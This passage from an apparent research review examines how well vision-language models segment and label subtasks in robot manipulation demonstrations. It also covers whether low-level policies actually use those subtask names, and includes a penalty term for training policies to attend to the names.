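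The low F1 scores are partly due to a strict threshold. A prediction for a two-second grasp fails if it is 0.4 seconds late, and the models saw only two frames per second. But the four models in the detailed analysis also had trouble with the level of detail, predicting about one and a half times the right number of segments in short videos and only 51% to 65% of the right number in long ones. A label could therefore cover one action in a short recording and two in a long one, and a fixed vocabulary does not solve this partition problem.

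*DexStitch* (2026) found a similar weakness at the boundaries. Two general models labelled about 30 percentage points fewer frames correctly than a classifier trained for the task, and their segment F1 at 50% overlap was between a third and a half of the classifier's. They were worst at recognising the movements between skills, with F1 scores of 0.41 and 0.18, compared with 0.89 for the classifier.

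Other checks are easier to pass. In *Automatic Labelling for Bimanual Mobile Manipulation* (Lu and Pan, 2026), a model gave the same answer three times in a row for 87.4% of the outputs on selected tasks, but a model can repeat a wrong answer. Nine reviewers accepted 90.5% of the pipeline's divisions and 78.7% of its labels for the robot's arms. People may accept a plausible label they would not have written themselves, so comparing the output with independently written labels would be a harder test.

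Even a perfect score would show only that the model agrees with human viewers, who may themselves misjudge what the demonstrator intended.

### Whether the policy uses the names

A robot may not perform a subtask even when the subtask is named correctly. *Steerable Vision-Language-Action Policies for Embodied Reasoning and Hierarchical Control* (2026) gives an example in which the high-level model repeatedly issued the command "grasp the screw", but the low-level policy did not recognise the screw and picked up something else.

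Conversely, a robot can succeed when given the wrong subtask names. Kang, Tamarkin and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language Grounded Task-Context-Aware Imitation Learning for Robotic Disassembly*, had a robot arm unplug connectors while a vision-language model chose each subtask. In a test of 150 choices, GPT-5 was right 97.3% of the time and the smaller Qwen3-VL-8B 53.3%. Yet the robot succeeded in 81% of trials with the smaller model, compared with 94% with GPT-5. Kang and colleagues explain that the low-level policy also receives camera images and force readings, so a wrong name does not always matter.

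They added a penalty to make the policy pay attention to the name of the target. During training, the program replaces the correct name with a wrong one and compares the errors in the predicted movement:

penalty = max(0, error with the correct name − error with the wrong name + 0.1).

If the policy ignores the name, its prediction error is the same with the correct name and the wrong one, and the penalty stays at 0.1. The penalty reaches zero only when the wrong name makes the prediction worse by at least 0.1. This discourages the policy from ignoring the latent, and it needs no labels beyond the names already in the data. The robot chose the right object in 13 of 30 trials without the penalty and 20 with it. When the researchers also added a component that links the words to parts of the image, the robot chose correctly in all 30. The penalty does not depend on whether the training names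 are correct, so if they were wrong, the policy would still learn to rely on them.

Evidence that subtask names improve performance is mixed. In *Multi-Granularity Language-Guided Imitation Learning via Instruction Decomposition* (2026), performance fell when markers such as "Step 2" replaced the descriptions, so the descriptions helped by doing more than marking the stage of the task. *Language-Critique Imitation Learning from Suboptimal Demonstrations* (2026) used comments on progress and movement instead of subtask names. For one of its two kinds of policy, accurate but wordy comments were no better than short comments shuffled between situations.

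Wei and colleagues raised success on the long LIBERO tasks from 95.0% to 98.2%, but they also added a planner that chose each subtask during execution, so the labels may not account for the whole gain. *SuperSuit* (2026) reports that adding verified subtask labels produced zero, one and two more successes out of 20 on three tasks, and describes these gains as too small to establish a benefit.
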